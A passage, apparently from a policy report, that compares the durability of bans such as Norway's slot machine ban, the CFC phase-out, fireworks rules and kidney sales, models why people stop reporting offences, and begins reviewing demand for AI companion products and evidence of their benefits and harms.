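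| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Any gambling | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.7 |

Machine gambling fell by 17.2 percentage points between the first two periods, while bingo halls and foreign websites gained 0.6 points each. Even if all their new customers were former machine players, they would account for only about 7% of the fall.

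Participation figures can miss a few people who gamble heavily, so revenue is a useful check. Total revenue fell from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. The machines had earned about 5.3 billion of the 2005 total, so revenue from everything else rose by about 1.5 billion. This means that at most a little over a quarter of the machines' revenue moved to other recorded games, and some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. These totals may not include money spent on foreign websites.

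The evidence has weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people selected for the June 2010 survey took part, the surveys had no comparison country, and gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark. Engebø worked for the Norwegian gambling regulator as well as the University of Bergen. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain a fall from 18.7% to 1.5%.

*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former machine players through the ban. Afterwards, they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, and even the most active players cut down. The study found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of a shift to other games. A slot machine has to be where customers will pass it, so inspectors can find it easily, and a grocer who hosts an illegal one puts the rest of the business at risk.

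*Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is less encouraging. Surveys before and after the ban found no significant change in how common gambling was among people with a gambling problem. In later interviews, about half of the machine users had cut down sharply or stopped gambling, while the rest gambled as much as before or more. But SINTEF interviewed only 48 gamblers, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem, so the split may not hold for ordinary players.

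The main evidence for substitution is a study of 99 people in treatment for gambling addiction, described in Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems*. Most patients treated before the ban had played slot machines, compared with only a third of those treated after it. The later patients were younger and better educated, had larger debts and often played poker or other games online. But the two groups were mostly different people, so the study shows that online gambling was creating new patients, not that machine players had moved online.

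The estimated share of people with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.0% in 2013, then rose to 4.5% in 2019. Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022*, put it at 2.9%. Changes in survey methods may explain some of this movement. Rossow (2014), in *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*, warns that chance alone can move the figures because samples include so few problem gamblers.

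Norway's removal of the machines seems to have worked better than a partial cut would have. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that gambling revenue rose when South Australia limited the number of machines in each venue. Players could still use the machines that were left.

The ban also needed political support, because the machines had provided income for Norwegian charities. In *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, Rossow and Hansen (2016) call the country an exceptional case and suggest that media coverage of gambling problems and compensation for lost revenue made the restrictions politically feasible.

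The internet has been a harder test for Norway. Norsk Tipping opened its own online casino in 2014 to draw players away from foreign sites, and by 2025 it had 400,000 players, about 9% of adults. The regulator's annual review, Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), estimates that unlicensed foreign companies take 13% of all gambling revenue and 31% of revenue from the types of game in which they compete with legal operators. In 2025, the helpline received 422 first-time calls mainly about online casinos, and 273 of them concerned only foreign sites.

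By early 2026 the regulator had blocked 238 foreign sites. It thought the foreign market might have grown but could not be sure, because it had used different data for the previous year's estimate. That October the public broadcaster NRK reported that the money going to foreign companies had risen despite the government's measures (Vikan and Rangnes, 2026, *Kulturministeren om Curaçao-avsløringer*). The government will now assess whether blocking works (Evans, 2026, *Norway to assess impact of blocking unlicensed gambling websites*). It has also proposed another legal substitute, online poker run by Norsk Tipping (Evans, 2026, *Norway proposes online poker legislation to combat unregulated activity*).

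### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, at first required countries to halve production of the main CFCs. Governments later agreed to end nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Countries have now phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers.

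Demand for CFCs was large but indirect. Customers wanted cold food and hairspray, and few knew or cared which chemical was used. Once manufacturers had substitutes, a household could buy a new refrigerator without giving anything up.

Supply was also easy to control, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. These companies had the expertise to develop the substitutes, so they could expect to keep many of their customers. The treaty prohibited members from trading CFCs with countries that refused to join, which made staying outside expensive. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped factories in poorer countries switch to substitutes. Asthma inhalers were exempt until manufacturers had safe alternatives.

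The treaty also has no built-in end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compared it with arms control and environmental treaties and found that none of them set conditions for ending the whole agreement.

Some people still evaded the ban. In the mid-1990s American drivers needed CFCs to refill older car air conditioners, and a high federal tax made smuggling profitable. In Miami, CFCs were reportedly the second-largest smuggled good by value, after illegal drugs. This market shrank as owners scrapped or converted their old equipment.

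A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Researchers later used measurements to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using the chemical because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

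The extra emissions were only about 4% of the late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year, so the ban held even at its worst point. CFC-11 also mixes into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it without the producer's cooperation.

Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them too.

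### Safer versions of the same product

Many safety rules last because a safer version of the product does the job just as well. Since 1982, for example, the blade on a new walk-behind mower sold in the United States has had to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. Most mower manufacturers are also established companies that can't hide a factory or a national chain of retailers from inspectors.

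Old-fashioned light bulbs are a similar case. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes research by Zahar Koretsky, who attributes the bulbs' replacement to a rare agreement between industry, governments and consumers. Efficient bulbs eventually cost less to run and lasted longer, so buyers had little reason to look for the old ones.

A safety rule can fail if it makes the product annoying to use. US regulators effectively required most 1974 cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device made the cars safer, but drivers noticed it on every trip and hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974.

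### Consumer fireworks

Fireworks laws had to work against some real demand, because a sparkler is a poor substitute for a rocket. In a review, Wisse and colleagues (2010) found that eye injuries from fireworks were 87% less common in countries with restrictive laws. These countries may differ in other ways, including how they celebrate, but the gap is large.

American fireworks bans led to much less illegal trade than cannabis bans, perhaps because people mostly buy fireworks for one or two holidays a year, so a dealer gets little regular business. Many Americans could also drive to a state with looser rules. Most states still relaxed their limits.

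Until 2017, Pennsylvania shops could sell the larger consumer fireworks to visitors from other states but not to most Pennsylvanians. The state then let its own residents buy them and added a 12% tax. Legislators changed the law without pressure from gang violence or crowded prisons. The old law annoyed residents and raised less revenue, and voters could not easily see the injuries it prevented.

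The US federal ban on the most powerful firecrackers, including cherry bombs and M-80s, has been in force since 1966. People still make and sell these devices illegally, but legal fireworks satisfy most of the demand. Some governments have become stricter. In 2025 the Dutch parliament voted to ban consumer fireworks after years of injuries and attacks on emergency workers.

### Payment for organs

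People with failing kidneys have a much stronger reason to break the law. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and each year thousands die or become too ill for surgery while they wait. Yet almost every country bans payment for organs, and the bans have mostly held.

American prosecutors won their first conviction under the 1984 organ law only in 2011, when a New York broker admitted arranging three illegal kidney sales. They probably missed other cases, but American hospitals were by then transplanting almost 17,000 kidneys a year. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that 5% to 10% of kidney transplants worldwide involved illegal trade. That estimate is old and rests on scattered reports, but if it was roughly right, thousands of patients a year were buying kidneys, while at least nine in ten transplants involved no illegal trade.

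A transplant is much harder to hide than a drug deal. It requires surgeons, a hospital and tests to match the donor with the patient. The patient then needs medicine and check-ups for life, so doctors at home will usually discover a transplant done abroad.

Patients from rich countries traveled to buy kidneys, especially in the 2000s, when Pakistan and the Philippines were among the main destinations. Israel reduced this trade without prosecuting patients. A 2008 law stopped insurers from paying for transplants abroad that involved illegal organ sales, and the number of Israelis who went abroad for a kidney fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. A government can refuse to pay for an illegal transplant and still treat the patient who comes home with one. Surrogacy bans are harder to enforce this way, because a penalty for the parents can also harm the child.

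Patients also have partial substitutes for buying a kidney. Dialysis keeps many of them alive, and some receive a kidney from a relative or a deceased donor. In a kidney exchange, two patients whose relatives are willing but incompatible donors can swap donors. Congress confirmed in 2007 that these exchanges do not count as payment. The exception increased the supply of kidneys and has not led to legal sales. Some American legislators now want to go further and offer a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

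Iran is the exception to the worldwide ban. Since 1988 it has let living donors accept money for a kidney. The government pays the donor a fixed sum, the patient usually adds a negotiated amount, and a patients' association introduces donor and patient. To discourage transplant tourism, Iran does not let foreigners buy kidneys from Iranians. Supporters reported that this system had eliminated the waiting list by 1999, but critics replied that many poor patients never got onto it.

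Iran's legal kidney market has both buyers and sellers, which shows that bans elsewhere are preventing trade that would otherwise happen. Many Iranian sellers regretted their choice. In a 2001 study, the surgeon Javaad Zargooshi found that 85% would not sell a kidney again.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

There is much less evidence of demand for cloned children. Dolly, the cloned sheep whose birth was announced in 1997, was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs, and a human pregnancy with similar odds would be extremely dangerous. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal statute against it, although the FDA claims authority to stop attempts. Nobody has proved that a cloned human has been born anywhere, including in places without a clear ban, so the bans are probably not the main reason there are no confirmed cases.

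Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

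Even that experiment met little medical need. He was trying to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father had, but fertility clinics could already prevent transmission from father to child. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have clinics test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. Very few couples have no chance of producing such an embryo.

Demand for embryo editing could grow if it became safe enough to give healthy children other advantages. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. The bans have not yet been tested by a product that is safe, effective and attractive to many parents.

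### Research on technological restraint

The research group AI Impacts has looked for broader lessons in cases of "resisted technological temptation". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could expect substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. Researchers brainstormed, asked other people for suggestions and searched the literature, then chose promising cases to study.

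By 2023, the group had completed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate) and human challenge trials (in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine). Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. He suggests that challenge trials could have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

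Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. A company that infected volunteers without permission would have broken the rules and lost its standing among doctors. He also thinks regulators lean towards caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. But norms can change quickly. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

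As in the nuclear case, the benefits in the other two cases may not go to the people who make the decisions. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason for doubt. A cooler climate could be worth trillions of dollars to the world without making any company rich, whereas Norway's slot machine operators knew exactly what income they would lose.

AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, so its collection also can't show how often restraint succeeds. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible examples that the group has not investigated.

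Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though he said that many needed much further analysis. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he argues that such lists probably undercount restraint, because abandoned projects leave fewer traces than finished ones. He also accepts that it can be hard to tell why a project ended. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the weak batteries of the time may explain it just as well. If engineers dropped a technology because it worked badly, the case is not evidence about whether people can resist a technology they want.

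*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same doubts as Maas about applying such cases to advanced AI, which is likely to be very useful long before its development would have to stop.

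## Which features predict erosion or stability

Almost every country still bans the sale of kidneys, and Norway's privately run slot machines have not come back, although many people wanted both. Bans on alcohol and sports betting did not last. Ten features of a ban and its market might explain the difference.

### Ten candidate features

A ban is more likely to erode when people used the product regularly beforehand, because they know what they are losing. Drinkers and sports bettors fit this pattern well. But most Norwegians who had played slot machines gave them up after the ban, and some French couples get round the law against surrogacy even though they may hire a surrogate only once.

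A ban is more likely to last if there is a good legal substitute, because the substitute draws away customers who would otherwise pay a lawbreaker. The replacements for CFCs worked this way. But a substitute can also sustain demand for what is banned. State lotteries gave Americans a legal way to bet, and legal casinos and sports betting followed.

Bans are also more likely to last when suppliers are few and visible, because inspectors know where to look. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Online poker is a counterexample. A few well-known sites dominated the American market, but they operated from abroad, and removing them took more than four years.

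A ban is more likely to erode when people can easily get the banned product or service from elsewhere, either by travelling, as with surrogacy, or by having it sent to them, as with abortion pills. But patients from rich countries also travelled to buy kidneys, and their home countries' bans on kidney sales held.

A ban is also more likely to last if the legal duty falls on a few companies with licences and assets to lose, and more likely to erode if it falls on users or thousands of small sellers. Legislators can choose who bears this duty, whereas they can't choose most of the other features. Italy's law on surrogacy abroad punishes the parents, while Australia's social media law punishes the platforms and not the children. Even so, most Australian children who had accounts before the rule still had one three months later.

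A ban is more likely to erode when people use the product in private and everyone involved wants the exchange, because nobody complains and the police have to find offences themselves. Sports betting fits this pattern, since neither the bettor nor the bookmaker wants to call the police. Fireworks are not private, since the whole street can hear them, but most American states relaxed their limits anyway.

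A ban is more likely to last when the technology has identifiable victims, meaning particular people whose injuries the public can see. Victims and their families complain, and legislators remember them, as with the children killed by lawn darts. The ozone treaty, however, has lasted without any such victim. A ban can also create victims, and this can weaken it. The Mennesson twins spent years without full legal recognition in France, and their case weakened the French rule on surrogacy.

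A rule is more likely to last if social norms support it, meaning that most of the people it binds think it is right. American cities where Prohibition was unpopular enforced it less. But a ban can last without majority support. Roth's surveys found that most people in Germany and Spain favored legal surrogacy, which both countries still ban.

A ban is more likely to erode when it costs the government tax revenue and when an industry is waiting for legalisation. American gambling is the clearest example. Bihar is a counterexample, since it has kept its alcohol ban despite the lost revenue.

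Finally, a ban is vulnerable in court if someone with enough money to sue can argue that it violates a constitution, treaty or other higher law. Such challenges helped undo the federal law on sports betting and France's treatment of children born through surrogacy. The Norwegian slot machine operators also sued, but they lost.

### Scoring the cases

In the table, E means a feature pointed towards erosion around the time the ban began, S means it pointed towards stability, and M means it was mixed or unclear.

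| Ban | Habit | Substitute | Suppliers | Outside supply | Private use | Victim | Norms | Revenue | Duty | Courts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, US | E | E | E | E | E | M | M | E | E | S | Eroded |
| Sports betting, US | E | M | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | Eroded |
| Consumer fireworks, US states | S | M | M | E | S | M | E | E | M | S | Eroded |
| Surrogacy, France | S | M | S | E | M | M | M | S | M | E | Partly eroded |
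| Copied weight-loss drugs, US | E | M | M | E | M | M | E | E | S | S | Evaded, still in force |
| Private slot machines, Norway | E | M | S | M | S | M | M | M | S | E | Held |
| CFCs, worldwide | M | S | S | M | M | E | M | S | S | S | Held |
| Kidney sales, US | S | M | S | E | S | S | S | S | S | S | Held |
| Social media under 16, Australia | E | M | S | M | E | M | M | M | S | E | Too early |

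Every score is a judgement, as the row for alcohol shows. Habit clearly scores E, and so does substitute, because soft drinks don't intoxicate. Suppliers are harder to score. In 1919 the breweries and distilleries were large and visible, which would justify an S, and the ban did close or convert them. But small illegal producers could replace them. García-Jimeno reports that most illegal liquor at first came from international smuggling, and that hidden domestic stills later caught up with demand. Suppliers and outside supply therefore both score E.

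Private use scores E because the ban closed the saloons and left people to drink at home or in illegal bars. The victim column gets an M because drinkers' families suffered visibly, but a wife who went to the police might have had to expose her own husband. Norms also get an M. The ban had wide support, with Democrats in the House of Representatives backing the Eighteenth Amendment by 140 to 64 and Republicans by 138 to 62, but the big cities were largely against it, and New York alone would score E.

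For Prohibition, revenue scores E (erosion) because governments had taxed alcohol and brewers wanted their business back. The duty to comply also scores E because it fell on sellers, who soon numbered in the thousands, and local officials decided how hard to pursue them. A supporter of the ban complained in 1926 that this was "the worst form of local option". Courts score S (stability) because the ban was in the Constitution and judges couldn't strike it down, although many treated offenders leniently.

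For Norway's slot machines, habit scores E because at least a fifth of the population had played in the past year. The substitute scores M because the state company's machines arrived only after about two years and limited players' losses. Suppliers score S because just over 100 operators ran the machines, and duty scores S because the authorities could hold shopkeepers responsible as well as operators. Outside supply scores M because nobody could hide an imported machine in a grocery shop, but players could easily reach foreign gambling websites. Private use scores S because people played the machines in public. Victim scores M because addicted players were both victims and willing customers. Norms also score M because the public was worried about the machines, yet players still put billions of kroner a year into them.

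Revenue is the most debatable score in this row. The private operators stood to lose a great deal, which suggests E, but the government planned to give the business to its own company and compensated the charities that had relied on it, which suggests S. The table therefore scores revenue between the two. It scores courts E because the operators had both the money and a reason to sue. Changing that to S because they lost would be circular, since the score is meant to help predict the outcome.

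### Why people stop reporting offences

Whether anyone reports an offence depends partly on social norms, whether the offence has a victim and whether it happens in private. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) model this problem in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* and stress how much the authorities depend on private reports. In a 2014 survey of fraud examiners that they cite, tips first revealed 42.2% of frauds, while law enforcement agencies uncovered 2.2%.

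In the model, each person has a preferred level of some behaviour and chooses a level before meeting a randomly assigned partner. The law sets a cap. The state detects a few offences itself, and otherwise depends on partners to report. Anyone caught above the cap pays a fine and has to come down to it. Apart from the harm that other people's behaviour causes, each person's costs are:

Cost = a × (own behaviour − preferred behaviour)² + (1 − a) × (own behaviour − partner's behaviour)² + any fine

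The weight a lies between 0 and 1. When it is small, people care much more about matching their partner than about getting what they personally prefer.

Only people who obey the law can safely report an offence, because an investigation would also expose a reporter who had broken it. Enforcement therefore depends on how many people comply. Suppose the state detects 10% of offences and every law-abiding partner reports the rest. If 10% of people break the law, an offender has a 91% chance of getting caught. If 80% break it, the chance falls to 28%, even with the same fine and policing. Unless the fine is very high, the same law can lead to either full compliance or widespread law-breaking, depending on what people expect others to do.

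A sudden, strict ban can push a society towards widespread law-breaking. Suppose people drink in pairs, and the number of drinks they would prefer in an evening ranges from 0 to 10, with an average of 6. Let a be the weight each person gives to their own preference, with the rest going to matching their companion. If a is 0.1, someone who would prefer none still has 5.4 drinks and someone who would prefer 10 has only 6.4, so companions never differ by more than one drink.

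Now the government suddenly caps drinking at 3 drinks. People who formed their habits under the old law may keep them, but newcomers must obey. An older drinker who has 5.5 drinks meets a newcomer who has 6.2. Reporting the newcomer would cut him to 3 drinks and widen the gap between them from 0.7 to 2.5, so the older drinker says nothing. The newcomers expect this, so they all ignore the cap. Some later newcomers obey, but law-breaking never disappears. In this example, any cap below 4.4 would leave every older drinker with no reason to report.

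Suppose instead that the government lowers the cap in small steps. Each new group gives up very little, so even a small risk of a fine makes obeying worthwhile. The next group then meets companions who drink less, so it finds the next cut just as easy. The society can reach a cap of 3 with everyone complying throughout.

The result holds when a is small, the state detects few offences and the fine is too low to force compliance on its own. The model also assumes that people choose their habits once, that reporting costs nothing and that partners meet at random. Acemoglu and Jackson relax some of these assumptions. If reporting has a cost, people will tolerate some forbidden behaviour just above the cap. If lawbreakers can find one another, as smugglers do, fewer of them meet someone who would report them. Trade in banned things that buyers and sellers both want is closer to smuggling than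 to the random meetings of the basic model, so private reporting should enforce these bans less effectively from the start.

Harm to the partner has the opposite effect. In the basic model, if one person's behaviour hurts their partner badly enough, people will want to obey the law so that they can report others, and a stricter cap reduces law-breaking. This is a reason to expect bans with an identifiable victim to last longer, provided the victim can complain.

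The model also suggests that an unpopular ban can weaken other laws. For example, someone who breaks a very strict drug law may not want to talk to the police about a burglary.

### Evidence on sudden and gradual bans

Acemoglu and Jackson offer smoking as an example of gradual tightening. Governments banned it first in places such as restaurants, cinemas and bars, then in shared and private offices, and attitudes changed during those years. But people were also learning more about the dangers of smoke, so the example can't show how much the order of the bans mattered.

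American Prohibition is a hard case for gradualism, because its supporters won local and state bans first and the national ban still failed. In the model, each step changes norms only because people comply with it. The national ban may have failed partly because the earlier bans demanded little change in behaviour. Enforcement was usually mild, and García-Jimeno calls shipments from other states probably the biggest loophole. Congress banned shipments into dry states in 1913, over President Taft's veto, but the authorities barely enforced this law either. The national ban was also a sudden change for many large cities that had never chosen to go dry.

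An experiment in rural Bangladesh tested how families respond when they learn of a law that conflicts with local custom. About 59% of Bangladeshi women aged 20 to 24 had married before the legal age of 18. In 2017 a new law raised the maximum prison term for facilitating such a marriage from one month to two years, but let courts permit a marriage at any age "in the best interests of the minor". Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj (2025), in *Can the law affect attitudes and behavior in the absence of strict enforcement?*, showed families one of three nearly identical versions of a short video drama. The first mentioned only the old law, the second added the harsher punishments, and the third described both the punishments and the exception.

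Ten months later, adolescent girls in families that had heard only about the punishments were 7 percentage points more likely to have married than girls in the comparison group. The increase appeared only in families where the father or an elder had watched the video as well as the mother. When the video also mentioned the exception, the estimated increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that the exception softened the reaction, but the exception did not make families more willing to delay marriage than they had been under the old law.

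Amirapu and colleagues suggest that some parents hurried to marry off their daughters before enforcement of the new penalties began, and that elders reacted against a law they found too far from their own views. Only the elders' reaction resembles Acemoglu and Jackson's argument, and it works through family pressure rather than through people reporting less to the police. The experiment shows that news of a stricter law can increase the behaviour the law forbids, at least where enforcement is weak.

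Laws can also change norms in the intended direction. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, asked about 5,800 people in Britain and China to judge acts just above or below a legal limit, such as selling alcohol to a customer slightly too young or just old enough. The acts were almost identical apart from their legality, so any sudden drop in approval at the limit was probably due to the law itself. Approval dropped sharply for selling alcohol to minors, sex with minors and bringing undeclared cash into a country, but little or not at all for speeding and drink-driving. Lane and colleagues (2023) added American participants and again found that laws can influence norms.

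These judgements concern hypothetical acts, and someone can disapprove of a sale and still make it. But the results complicate the norms column in the table. If a ban can create the norm that supports it, public opinion measured years later may partly reflect the ban. The norms score should therefore use opinion from around the time the ban began, but for many old bans nobody recorded it.

### Few cases and famous ones

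Three features separate the six bans with clear outcomes: the three bans that eroded all score worse on suppliers, revenue and duty than the three that lasted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has only nine rows, while ten features with three possible scores each allow 59,049 combinations. A feature unrelated to erosion and equally likely to score E or S would match all six outcomes one time in 64. With ten such features, the chance that at least one would match is about 15%.

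Suppliers and duty have the same score in seven of the nine rows, because when a few large firms supply a market, they are usually the ones the law can punish. The table therefore can't show which of the two features matters. The scores may also be biased, since anyone who assigns them today knows how most of the cases turned out.

The number of Es doesn't predict the outcome well either. French surrogacy and Norwegian slot machines have two each, but the surrogacy ban partly eroded while the slot machine ban held. A single open route abroad may weaken a ban if customers will pay to use it, even when the authorities control clinics at home well.

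Selection is a more serious problem, because people mostly study bans that caused trouble. Suppose a country has 100 bans, of which 90 hold without attracting attention and ten become notorious. If seven of the notorious bans erode, a historian who studies only those ten will find a failure rate of 70%, when the true rate is 7%. Caulkins warns against generalising from a "famous few" and adds that specialists in one market usually write for each other, so few researchers compare bans.

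Some erosion may depend more on the place than on the product. Caulkins finds that the American states that legalised cannabis early overlap considerably with those that expanded access to abortion and allowed assisted suicide, which suggests a common political cause. Gambling follows a different pattern. California and Alaska legalised cannabis early but resisted sports betting, while North Carolina allowed sports betting but not even medical cannabis, so differences between the products must also matter. Caulkins speculates that legal gambling caused less controversy partly because gamblers came from every social class and the public did not associate them with crime. None of the ten features covers users' public image.

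### Features with causal evidence

Evidence about who should bear the duty comes from tax collection. American states collect diesel tax at different points in the supply chain, and some have changed the point over time. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016) found that states raised more revenue when they collected the tax from distributors or their suppliers instead of from retailers, probably because retailers evaded more of it. The study supports placing the duty higher in the supply chain, but because diesel is legal, it does not show how large the effect would be for a ban.

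The best evidence on how the number of suppliers affects a ban comes from a single event. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20% and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions mostly recovered within 18 months. Relying on a few suppliers made the market easy to disrupt, but only until drug makers found other sources. Midgette and Reuter observe that producers of synthetic drugs can now choose from a wide range of substitute chemicals, which makes such a success harder to repeat.

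American Prohibition provides some causal evidence that outside supply weakens a ban, since drunkenness arrests in dry cities fell further when neighbouring states also went dry. The evidence that governments' desire for revenue weakens bans is less strong. City budgets did not predict votes against Prohibition, and most of the other support comes from the order in which states legalised gambling.

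Exposure to courts differs from the other features because rulings are direct evidence that a court can end a ban. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law on sports betting, for example, and no statistical comparison is needed to establish that. It is still unknown how often court challenges succeed among all the bans that someone could challenge.

The evidence that habitual users, substitutes, private use and identifiable victims help predict whether a ban lasts comes mainly from comparisons between bans. The arguments are plausible, but no study cited here changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed. Even the stronger studies mostly measure compliance, supply or attitudes over a few years, so they explain evasion better than repeal, which can come decades later or not at all.

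A fairer test would score each new ban before anyone knew the outcome. Caulkins proposes something close to this, an "Illegal Market Impact Assessment" that would predict how buyers and sellers will respond before a government imposes or lifts a ban. He concedes that the requirement could delay urgent bans, and that officials would struggle to decide which bans need an assessment because the illegal market doesn't exist yet. But if governments published the predictions, researchers could later check them against the results of both failed bans and successful ones that drew little attention.

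## What AI companion rules forbid and how much people want the product

Most rules on AI companions took effect in 2026 or will take effect in 2027, so researchers can still predict how the rules will fare. To do that, they need to know exactly what each rule forbids and how strongly people want what it forbids.

### How companion products work

Most AI companions run on a large language model, a program that generates text and can hold a conversation. The developer or the user writes a description of a character, such as a sarcastic older brother or a devoted girlfriend, and the app gives it to the model along with the user's latest message. The model then replies in character. The app also saves facts about the user, such as the name of a pet or a quarrel at work, and gives them to the model in later chats. If the company deleted these notes, the character would have the same personality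 but no record of the user.

Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user one companion to name and design. Character.AI offers millions of characters, most of them made by other users. Both are persona products, meaning AI services whose appeal lies in a stable character with its own name, manner and memory. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) notes that companion chatbots generally track intimate details about their users and millions of people treat them as friends, mentors or romantic partners.

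General assistants such as ChatGPT can also provide companionship. They can remember earlier chats, speak aloud and take on the manner a user asks for. Someone may start by asking for help with homework and end up talking about loneliness. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, had confided in ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

Rules on AI companions are hard to draft. A law that covers only companion apps leaves general-purpose chatbots available on the same phone as a close substitute, but a law that covers every chatbot that can act as a friend also covers tools that children use for school.

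### How many people use them

Estimates of demand vary widely because surveys define a companion differently. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, asked teenagers about "digital friends or characters". The Pew Research Center asked about particular products and uses. The polling centre AP-NORC and the British government's AI Security Institute surveyed adults.

| Survey, 2025 | People surveyed | Question | Share |
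|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Pew | 1,458 US teenagers | Use Character.AI | 9% |
| Pew | 1,458 US teenagers | Have sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 1,437 US adults | Have used AI for companionship | 16% |
| AI Security Institute | 2,028 UK adults | Used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year | 33% |
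| AI Security Institute | 2,028 UK adults | Do so daily | 4% |

The legislative analysis in California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) shows that supporters of the bill, which Common Sense Media sponsored, cited the 72% figure. But in the same survey, the most common reasons for using companions were entertainment and curiosity, and only a third of teenagers had used them for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. Pew's figures suggest that far fewer use a dedicated companion service or seek emotional support from a chatbot.

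Company records also suggest that companionship is a small part of how people use general assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. Users were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so more than 300 million were about relationships and personal reflection. In many of these, users were probably asking for advice about other people rather than treating the chatbot as a friend.

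Strong attachment is rarer still. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The share is probably higher on services built for companionship. In the Common Sense Media survey, 31% of teenage users found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, but 80% spent more time with friends than with companions.

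Most users also pay little or nothing. The data company Appfigures estimated that by July 2025 people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million on them, or about a dollar per download. Many of the apps are free, so low spending doesn't prove that people would give them up easily. All of these figures are at least a year old, and use has probably grown since.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

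The best evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching videos or doing nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In another of their studies, people felt less lonely after each daily chat over a week. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether a companion displaces friends.

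Some users report much larger benefits. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and covered only people who had chosen to keep using the app, so it may have missed users who left because the app harmed or disappointed them.

In a longer experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The study also had no group that went without the chatbot.

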